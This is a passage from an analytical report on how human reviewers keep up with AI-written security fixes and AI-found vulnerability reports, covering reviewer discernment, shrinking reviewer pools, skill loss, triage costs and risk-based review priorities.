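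Reviewer expertise may come to matter more. When the 2021 experiment moved from a textbook flaw to a less familiar one, first-time detection fell from 65 to 21 per cent, and the warning helped much less. If attention stops helping, reviewers have to rely on knowledge, as with the cipher that reused its counter. But the experiment didn't include a group of specialists, so it shows that ordinary reviewers do worse on unfamiliar flaws, but not whether experts would too.

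The other is that experts' advantage over novices will shrink because experts will also fail to catch errors. They already fail sometimes, as with the official Linux repair in the 1Password study and the 21 regressions in Patch the Planet.

Both can be true, at different levels of difficulty. Suppose an expert's odds of catching a wrong fix are always ten times a general reviewer's. This number and the general reviewer's rates below are invented.

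| Error in the fix | General reviewer catches | Expert catches | Extra errors the expert catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly obvious | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| Subtle | 20% | 71% | 51 |
| Beyond nearly everyone | 1% | 9% | 8 |

As errors get harder, the expert's advantage in the last column grows and then falls sharply, even though the gap in skill stays the same. The expert's relative advantage is largest on the hardest errors, where the expert catches nine times as many as the general reviewer but still misses 91 out of 100. Replacing general reviewers with experts won't solve the problem when errors are that hard to catch.

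*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analysed 319 AI-written fixes for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found that just over half followed a fundamentally wrong strategy. The fixes mostly succeeded or failed outright, with almost no near misses. Reviewers could still miss the outright failures, because the study scored fixes by running tests, and a fix that fails those tests can still look correct to a reader. For example, the iteration limit in the parser example looks sensible but is also a wrong strategy.

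Those fixes also did much worse on security than the best agents in PatchBench. The near-agreement among Team Atlanta's reviewers is a better guide, and it suggests that many current errors belong in the middle row of the table, where replacing a general reviewer with an expert helps most. The supply of experts limits how many projects could do that. Some errors from newer models may already belong in the bottom row, but nobody has measured this.

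### Fewer wrong fixes, more escapes

Harder errors don't necessarily mean less secure software, because better models also make fewer errors. The share of all fixes that are wrong and get past review is

escaped share = share wrong × (1 − discernment)

The share of fixes that are wrong but pass review can fall with a stronger model, even if reviewers catch a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose 40 per cent of a weaker model's fixes are wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those. Then 12 per cent of all its fixes are wrong and pass review (0.4 × 0.3). If only 10 per cent of a stronger model's fixes are wrong but reviewers catch just 20 per cent of those, the figure falls to 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8).

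The total can still rise. In this table, which uses the same invented rates, the stronger model also produces ten times as many fixes.

| Each week | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes to review | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong fixes | 40 | 100 |
| Caught in review | 28 | 20 |
| Escaped errors | 12 | 80 |
| Correct fixes | 60 | 900 |

At these rates, more errors escape review whenever the volume of fixes grows by more than half. To keep escaped errors at 12 a week, reviewers would have to catch 88 per cent of the stronger model's wrong fixes, a higher share than they caught when the errors were easier to spot.

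The project's software may still be much safer overall if the 840 additional correct fixes a week close vulnerabilities that would otherwise have stayed open. Whether that is worth 80 escaped errors a week depends on how serious those errors are.

The example also shows how little review accomplishes with the stronger model. Without any review, errors would escape in 10 per cent of the stronger model's fixes, which is still less than the 12 per cent for the weaker model after review. Reviewers read 50 of the stronger model's fixes for each error they catch, compared with fewer than four of the weaker model's.

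Having to read 50 fixes to catch one bad one could make reviewers less alert. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking X-ray images of luggage for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who almost never find a target decide sooner that nothing is there. If code reviewers behave the same way, a better model would lower their discernment by being right more often, even if its remaining errors were no harder to see.

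The comparison with code is only partly sound. Like a luggage screener, a reviewer who approves hundreds of good fixes in a row has reason to expect that the next one is good. *Less is More* also shows that expectations matter in code review, because people found more in the same code after learning that security was the subject. But it didn't vary how often flawed code appeared, so it can't show how strong the effect of rarity would be. And a luggage screener usually recognises a weapon when it's clearly visible, while several of the reviewers who missed MD5 didn't know it was unsafe, so looking more carefully wouldn't have helped them. Because rarity affects how carefully people look, its effect should be strongest for errors that reviewers could catch if they were paying attention.

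A project could test this on its own reviewers by mixing in fixes it knows to be wrong and stopping them before release. This would make errors less rare and let the project measure discernment directly. The results would probably overstate the reviewers' ability, because a project can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. But if one fix in every 20 were planted, a team that reviewed 1,000 fixes would see 50 known errors, easily enough to tell whether it was catching 70 per cent of them or 20 per cent.

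## How many people are qualified to review, and whether the pool is shrinking

Very few people are qualified to review a given project's security fixes. A reviewer needs enough security skill to recognise the flaw, knowledge of the codebase, and the authority to accept a change into it. Someone who lacks one of these can help with a review but can't complete it alone.

The pool of qualified reviewers could be shrinking because reviewers are leaving, because fewer people are entering, or because fixes have become too hard for some of the reviewers who remain. US payroll data give fairly good evidence that fewer young people are entering jobs that lead to reviewing. The evidence that maintainers are leaving is weaker, and the claim that fixes have become too hard for some reviewers is based mostly on argument.

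### Why workforce totals mislead

ASIS's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* cites an estimate by ISC2, which certifies security professionals, that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024. Many monitor networks, respond to attacks or manage compliance, and seldom read source code. Those who do read code mostly know their own employer's and have no authority over anyone else's. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, explains that most open-source projects accept contributions from outsiders but let only a small, vetted group decide what goes in.

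Knowledge is unevenly spread even within that group. Suppose a project has 200 contributors, and eight of them can accept changes. Three of the eight know the file parser, and one of those three understands how attackers exploit memory errors. A fix for a memory error in the parser has one qualified reviewer, or none if that person is on holiday. The number of qualified reviewers can differ from fix to fix, so a workforce total doesn't show how many people could review a particular one.

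Widely used projects can have almost nobody available to review changes. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the developer spf13 describes 118 proposed changes waiting on Cobra, a library that the command-line tools for Kubernetes and GitHub depend on, and another 55 waiting on a second library, Afero. spf13 created both as a volunteer and hadn't meaningfully reviewed a change to either in months. Someone had reported a vulnerability in Afero in June 2025, and spf13 discovered the report only while writing the article. The Go programming language, by contrast, has full-time contributors paid by Google.

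Companies also have trouble hiring people who know their code. For the *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) surveyed 400 people responsible for hiring, training or managing technical staff. Organisations preferred retraining existing staff to hiring, largely because those staff already know the systems and the business. New hires took 53 per cent longer to become productive.

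### Maintainers who quit or fall behind

Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, asked them in late 2022 whether they had quit a project. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22 per cent had quit at least one and another 36 per cent had considered it. The most common reasons were competing priorities, loss of interest and burnout, and 38 per cent said the pay didn't make the work worthwhile. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* takes its title from the main result of a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers.

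These figures show that many maintainers are unhappy, but not that there are fewer of them. The 22 per cent had quit at some point, not necessarily that year, and some had probably moved on to other projects. Anyone who had left open source altogether probably didn't answer the survey. We would also need to know how many new maintainers had replaced them.

AI has since given maintainers another reason to leave. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced developers at open-source organisations. Mentors were tired of checking AI-written work and enforcing rules on AI use, and one organisation had withdrawn from the programme because it couldn't spare the time. That organisation has given up one way of training new maintainers, though it may well be maintaining its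 software as before, and one withdrawal isn't a trend.

Growth in the paid security workforce has stalled. ISC2's estimate of its size rose by 8.7 per cent in 2023 but by only 0.1 per cent in 2024. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US job postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 per cent from the same months of 2025. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports an especially large drop in postings for leadership roles. Postings could have fallen because employers want fewer staff or because fewer staff are quitting and need replacing, so the fall doesn't show that the workforce has shrunk.

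A project can also lose reviewing capacity without losing anyone. Cobra still had its creator, but its proposed changes weren't getting reviewed.

### Fewer young people entering

The best evidence on entry into the field comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. It compares occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations, which include software development, and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

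Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms has grown by 6 to 12 per cent. These figures also come from payroll data, quite possibly the same records, so they may not be independent confirmation.

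Whether AI caused the decline is much less certain. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) points out that conditions for young workers in exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption wasn't the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, but they note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The cause matters for the supply of reviewers mainly because a hiring slump caused by interest rates would probably end sooner than one caused by AI.

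The survey by Gerosa and colleagues seems to contradict the payroll data. The share of organisations reporting that AI had increased their entry-level technical staff in 2025 was eight percentage points higher than the share reporting a reduction. But this compares numbers of organisations, not jobs. If 20 firms in 100 each added one junior and 12 each cut ten, the lead would still be eight points despite a net loss of 100 jobs. Something like this may have happened, because organisations with at least 20,000 employees were the only size group in which more reported overall cuts to technical staff than increases. The ADP payroll sample also overrepresents large firms.

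A shortage of juniors takes years to become a shortage of reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* suggests that someone who starts as a junior developer in 2025 would not be expected to do senior architectural work until sometime between 2030 and 2035. Even then, the pool would shrink slowly. If it had 1,000 qualified reviewers, with 5 per cent leaving and 50 joining each year, a one-fifth drop in new reviewers, to 40 a year, would still leave about 920 people after ten years. The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, so for the next few years the growth in workload will probably affect reviewers much more than the fall in recruitment.

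### When the fixes get harder

The number of qualified reviewers could also fall without anyone leaving the project. Suppose a project has ten reviewers. Eight can judge a bounds check, four can judge a permission rule, and one can judge a change to cryptographic code. If models stop making mistakes in bounds checks, the remaining mistakes will be in fixes that only four reviewers, or one, can judge.

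*From Producing to Validating* (2026), which is mainly about freelancers, argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function would have. Yet clients tend to treat checking as the easier job and pay less for it. In PatchBench, stronger models made errors that were harder to catch. This is consistent with reviewers needing more skill as models improve, but it doesn't show that fewer people could recognise such errors, and stronger models may also write simpler fixes.

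Employers complain more about missing skills than about too few staff. ISC2 (2025) found that 95 per cent of respondents had at least one skill need and that 59 per cent had critical or significant ones, up 15 per cent in a year. ISC2 has stopped estimating how many more people the field needs because respondents now consider missing skills the bigger problem (ISC2, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, 2025). In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60 per cent of organisations say their teams lack the right skills.

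ISC2 sells certifications and SANS sells training, so both gain from concern about skills. They also asked about security work in general, much of which doesn't involve judging fixes. So the claim that fewer reviewers are qualified as fixes get harder is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

### How reviewers could lose their skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a similar problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the work they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the process by hand get worse at it, even though an emergency demands more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned while running it manually, and that their successors never get that practice.

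For security fixes, the loss could happen in these steps:

1. A developer without AI looks for the cause of a bug, compares possible repairs and writes one they can justify. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes this as learning that happens as a by-product of the work.
2. Some attempts fail, and finding out why teaches the developer how the code behaves.
3. Once an AI agent does the searching and writing, the developer sees a finished fix and learns little about the alternatives that failed.
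4. The resulting comprehension debt makes the developer more likely to accept a bad fix next time.
5. Experienced reviewers retire, and the people who replace them have only ever reviewed code that AI wrote.

Experiments have tested the middle steps, mostly with people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for help, including the complete solution, but they weren't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which, much like review, tested whether people could tell that code was wrong and why.

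Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. Those who kept asking it to find and fix their bugs averaged 24 per cent and took the longest. But the participants chose their own approach, so people who were already better at learning may have asked more questions.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI. Those with AI scored 89 per cent on the programming tasks, compared with 69 per cent for the others. In a later test, 12 of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of their code, compared with one of the 26 who hadn't. Students can understand code without remembering its exact lines, but the AI users also got lower grades on the retention tests.

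Pooling more studies makes the harm look less certain. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants, nearly all of them school or university students. It expressed the difference in exam results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average.

| Final exam | Average effect of learning with AI | 95% confidence interval |
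|---|---|---|
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed | +0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

Students who had learned with AI did much better if they could use it in the exam. When they couldn't, there was no clear difference on average, although the interval ranges from a moderate loss to a small gain. Results also varied widely between studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a separate trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised maths practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent.

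There is decent evidence that people can learn less when AI does the work for them, but not that they always do. None of these experiments followed experienced reviewers for long enough to see whether they lost skills they already had. The argument that they would still depends on the comparison with Bainbridge's operators.

AI also makes it harder for a project to tell which contributors have learned. In a study of competitive programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same work with AI yet differ in the skill they have acquired. One mentor interviewed by Xing and colleagues accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Some organisations now watch applicants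 write code in live interviews, which takes more of the mentors' time.

### What could enlarge the pool

AI could also turn more maintainers into qualified reviewers. Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that a language model can give developers security expertise they wouldn't normally have. This would most help maintainers who know the code and have the authority to change it but lack security skills. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* supports giving maintainers free access to advanced AI security tools for similar reasons.

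The way a tool teaches may matter too. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher or a tutor with a workbench where they could run and debug code. The workbench group learned most, whether they started with more or less knowledge than the typical participant. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these tools teaches better than learning without AI.

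Outside engineers can also provide security expertise. Anthropic has used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, security researchers, mostly from six independent firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical and confirmed 1,587 as real. The company has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers handle bug reports.

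This help was mainly with triage, so maintainers still had to handle the fixes. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs by then, and 75 had patches. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs, but some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Patch the Planet goes further by having outside engineers write fixes, but maintainers still decide whether to accept them.

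Greater demand for security review may not draw in more people. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of the 308 people working on security it surveyed were releasing code faster than security review could keep up. But US security job postings have fallen, and the share of organisations that told Gerosa and colleagues they were short of cybersecurity staff dropped from 54 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026. In open source, a greater need for reviewers doesn't automatically raise anyone's pay, because most users pay nothing.

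Projects can't quickly give new people the authority to accept changes either. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Even a lent engineer with all the security skill a project needs may have to work on it for a long time before its maintainers let them accept changes.

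The quickest way to get more qualified review may therefore be to pay existing maintainers for more of their time. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund does something like this, and spf13, who was in its first group, says the money made a real difference. The fund has reached about 200 projects, and spf13 estimates that all such programmes together cover thousands, a tiny share of those that need maintaining.

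## What review costs when AI finds the bugs

Paying maintainers for more hours helps only if the extra hours match the extra work. The most detailed figures on that work come from Anthropic's public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software. The dashboard covers triage in far more detail than the review of fixes, so any estimate of the total work has to start with triage.

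### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic passes candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. It also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, for example when they ask for everything at once. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

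| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a released patch | 629 |

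The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, so false alarms don't explain the steep drop after the first row. The firms haven't reviewed the other 31,590, which may contain more false alarms because the firms start with the findings that look most serious. Anthropic has sent some of the unreviewed candidates straight to maintainers. It calls human triage "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

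Maintainers have fixed the bugs in 629 of the 5,087 reports they received, or 12 per cent, but that figure probably understates the share of real bugs they will eventually fix. The number of reports in Anthropic's records more than doubled between early September and November, so many maintainers had probably had theirs for less than the usual 90 days. Some of the 3,225 reports that skipped outside review will also be false alarms, with nothing to fix.

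Anthropic's dashboard has no figures on how long reviewers spent on each fix. According to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), a flaw counts as patched if a patch landed after the report went out. We can't tell from this who wrote the patch, whether an AI system helped, or whether it was correct.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is a very critical reading of the same data. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its strongest models. Garrity counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September, against 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity also asks how Anthropic can claim a true positive rate of 94.2 per cent with so many duplicates and withdrawals. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the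 subject.

The figure of 217 fixed flaws comes from a ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. This lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the details to attackers in the meantime. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, Anthropic has reported 4,866 and has not yet reported 193, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The rest are the 217 fixed flaws, duplicates and withdrawals.

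Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures in *Glasswing* and treats the 217 as part of the dashboard's 629. Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger lacks the other 412. The most likely reason is that Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends, usually about 45 days after a patch comes out. The dashboard also contradicts the claim that fixes have stalled. Its count of patched flaws has risen by 208, from 421 to 629, since Garrity (2026) examined it in September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, while the ledger's count has risen by 15.

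At a rate of 208 patches in about two months, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those aren't real and others will never be fixed, but the backlog is still large.

VulnCheck has a better point about the true positive rate. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. A maintainer could therefore find many reports useless even if 94 per cent are true positives. In October Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 reports it had sent without outside review, but in November it counted only 3,225, mainly because it had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings. The drop is about as big as the rise in duplicates in the ledger. Up to a third of the reports counted in October may have repeated bugs Anthropic had already reported to the same maintainers.

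### A queue with too few reviewers

A simple model shows when a backlog starts to grow:

capacity per week = reviewers × hours each ÷ hours per item

When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the backlog grows by the difference every week. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some projects now get hundreds at once. Suppose a project has three volunteers who can each spare five hours a week, and each report takes five hours. They can handle three reports a week, which is just enough for the old rate. If ten a week arrive, the backlog grows by seven a week and reaches 364 after a year. A fourth volunteer would let them handle only one more report a week.

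Delays also grow before a project reaches its limit, because reports arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Under the usual textbook assumptions about random arrivals, the average time from receiving a report to finishing it is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If a project can review three reports a week, each report takes one week on average to get through review when two arrive per week, but ten weeks when 2.9 do. A project can therefore go from prompt to very slow with less than one extra report a week.

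The same people usually triage reports and review fixes. Suppose our three volunteers spend three hours triaging each report, half of the reports are real, and each real one leads to a fix that takes four hours to review. Three reports a week then need nine hours of triage and six hours of fix review, which uses all 15 hours. If five reports arrive and the volunteers triage them all, they have no time left to review fixes and so accept none, even though they are no worse at judging them.

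Robinson mentioned two to eight hours as the time a report might take a maintainer. At that rate, and with 2,000 working hours in a year, Anthropic's candidates would take

- 37,966 × 2 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 38 person-years at the low end
- 37,966 × 8 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 152 person-years at the high end

Robinson wasn't reporting measured times, and duplicates take less work, so this is only a rough guide. At $100 an hour, the total would be between $7.6 million and $30 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding people to do the work is much harder. Anthropic's reports have gone to 680 projects so far, and someone who can judge a flaw in one of them may know nothing about the others.

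In June, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and estimated that working through them all would take about 2.4 years at that pace. By November the backlog of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900, although Anthropic had sent thousands more reports.

### A hundred dollars of model use, a week of checking

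The AI Cyber Challenge analysis allows the same comparison for fixes. Zhang and colleagues spent about $222 on MultiRetrieval's attempts and $119.53 on model use for Claude Code. Checking each agent's fixes by hand then took a person-week. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $4,000, about 33 times Claude Code's bill and 18 times MultiRetrieval's.

Claude Code produced 33 correct fixes, so each one cost about $125, including less than $4 for the model. Making the model free would cut the total by only 3 per cent. Making it more accurate would help much more, because the same week of checking would yield more usable fixes. If Claude Code had produced about 45 correct fixes, as Team Atlanta's best agent did in 2026, each would have cost about $92.

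If the experts read only the 53 fixes that had passed the automatic checks, they spent about 45 minutes on each. Maintainers might need longer, because the organisers had planted and documented most of the vulnerabilities the experts worked on. On the other hand, two experts cross-checked the results, which is more than most projects do.

If 94 per cent of Anthropic's candidates were real and each needed its own fix, reviewers would have about 35,800 fixes to read. At 45 minutes each, reading them would take about 13 person-years, roughly a third of the lowest estimate for triage. This comparison depends heavily on the 45-minute figure, and a hard fix can take far longer.

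The gap can be even wider for triage. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) quotes the vendor Contrast Security on a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any fixes. The half hour is an optimistic assumption. At two hours per finding, the low end of Robinson's range, review would cost $512,000.

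### What curl's maintainers deal with

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations. In 2025 he estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the security reports curl received were legitimate. Many were made up by AI, including one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist. Early in 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send junk.

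The reports then improved, but there were no fewer of them. In the October talk, Stenberg describes them as polished and technically correct, but often wrong about whether a bug matters for security. Assessing one takes hours to days. Better reports take longer because a maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a nonexistent function, but has to work through a real bug to decide whether an attacker could use it. In the queue model, better AI has increased both the number of arrivals and the hours each one takes.

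Stenberg also says that reports rarely contain a fix, but that fixing a vulnerability is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it. This is consistent with 1Password's argument that judging a fix takes as much understanding as writing one, because curl's maintainers have already done most of the work of understanding the problem by the time they start on the fix. A maintainer who receives a finished fix with the report still has to do that work. The same is true when an outside firm has done the triage. The firm's report proves that the bug is real, but the maintainer still has to learn how it works.

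Fixes aren't quick everywhere. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, though that includes time when nobody was working on the fix. Stenberg was also speaking about a project whose maintainers know the code extremely well and have many automated tests.

On 6 November Stenberg described curl's experience with 45 reports from Anthropic, 34 of which curl had published. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers had rejected 19 of these 34 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. They had therefore confirmed about a quarter of the reports they had assessed. This is far below Anthropic's 94 per cent, but curl was judging whether each report described a vulnerability, and experts have audited its code so often that few serious flaws may be left. Other projects may get better results.

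### Companies fixing their own code

Companies seem to patch vulnerabilities faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since it released a security tool for them. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of Anthropic's serious findings. Anthropic says the companies were faster largely because they were repairing their own code.

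At a company, the engineer who wrote the code can check the finding and approve the fix the same afternoon, during paid hours. The company can postpone other work if the queue gets too long, and it doesn't have to explain the flaw to a stranger or agree on a publication date.

The two figures aren't a fair comparison, however. Anthropic doesn't say how many companies contributed to the 2,100, how serious the flaws were, or how many of the fixes were right, and a company that accepts fixes after a quick look will patch more flaws. So the comparison is decent evidence that ownership removes delays, but it isn't evidence of how well companies review fixes.

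### Who pays for the checking

Anthropic uses outside firms for much of the triage. In October it launched a free scanner that open-source projects can sign up for. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the new service sends reports to maintainers without human review, so the maintainers do the triage. This avoids the bottleneck at Anthropic, but it helps maintainers only if they have time.

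Projects can choose whether to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as intended for those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those projects may benefit from it. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that outsiders can't contribute much to triage unless the maintainers already trust them, and that reading a stranger's reports is about as productive as reading a model's output. If he is right, a project loses little by receiving the model's findings directly, and it gets them sooner.

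The person who sends a report doesn't have to spend the hours needed to review it. Someone can point an agent at a hundred projects for a few dollars each and leave volunteers with hundreds of hours of work. Robinson told Axios that many senders can no longer answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report. People running the same tools also tend to find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says duplicates have made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing open source* explains that in volunteer projects this work takes time away from releases and testing.

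Projects can make the people who submit changes do more of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about changes written by AI. Most were willing to review such a change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation of why the project needed it and evidence beyond the automatic tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these things are missing, more work falls on reviewers, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". The survey covered code changes in general and recorded what people said they would do, so it doesn't show how much time such requirements save.

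Cornelißen's own experience suggests that checking findings before reporting them can help get flaws fixed. The scanning project that Cornelißen helps run verifies every finding first, and the 15 projects it has reported to have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws. The scale is tiny next to Anthropic's, and Cornelißen's team chose the projects, but maintainers clearly act on verified reports. Verifying each finding also means the team can send far fewer reports.

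### Reviewing by risk

If reviewers can't read everything, they have to choose. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of oversight for AI-written code in regulated industries such as banking:

- For code that regulators consider critical, such as rules for approving loans, a person approves the plan before the agent writes anything and approves the result before release.
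- For code that affects customers, the agent writes and tests it alone, and a person approves the release.
- For internal tools, everything is automatic, and people step in only if monitoring finds a problem.

Kang argues that the rules that banks work under require some review, but that reviewing everything would use up the time that agents save. Kang estimates that the three levels would keep 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of unsupervised agents, though this estimate comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from a trial.

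The order of the tests in such rules matters. Kang wants any change that the system can't classify confidently to get the strictest review, but the published procedure puts the test for direct contact with customers before the test for confidence. So an uncertain change to an internal tool gets the strictest review, while an equally uncertain change to a customer-facing system gets the middle level.

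Ranking security findings by severity, the obvious method, doesn't help much if nearly all of them look severe. Garrity reports that among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude 88 per cent of the time, so their review doesn't close the gap. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply their own project's rules, which Claude doesn't have. A project that read only what Claude rated high or critical would skip fewer than one in ten of these findings, and the maintainers' more selective ratings aren't available until someone has done the triage.

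curl has found a way to use severity anyway. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues. Private handling, which takes more effort, is now for serious flaws. Other people can help with the public ones, but attackers can read them too.

A flaw's severity is also a poor guide to the risk of its fix. A careless repair to a minor bug in a login system can let anyone in. A better measure for fixes is how much loss an hour of review is likely to prevent. In Monperrus's terms, this is *e* × *h* × *L* divided by the hours a review takes, where *e* is the chance that the fix is wrong, *h* is the chance that a reviewer notices, and *L* is the loss if the error goes unnoticed.

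| Kind of fix | Fixes a week | Hours to review one | Wrong | Reviewer catches | Loss per escaped error | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | 70 | 0.5 | 5% | 80% | $5,000 | $400 |
| Permission rule | 20 | 2 | 20% | 60% | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Cryptographic code | 10 | 4 | 20% | 20% | $200,000 | $2,000 |

Reading every fix would take 115 hours a week, but suppose the team has only 60. If it reads fixes as they arrive, it reviews about half of each kind and prevents losses of roughly $112,000 a week. If it reads all the permission rules and then as many cryptographic fixes as it can, it prevents $160,000. Slightly more wrong fixes get through this way, 6.9 a week instead of 6.6, but they do much less damage. Permission rules come first because this team is bad at spotting cryptographic mistakes, even though those mistakes cost more. The order could change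 if a cryptographer joined the team.

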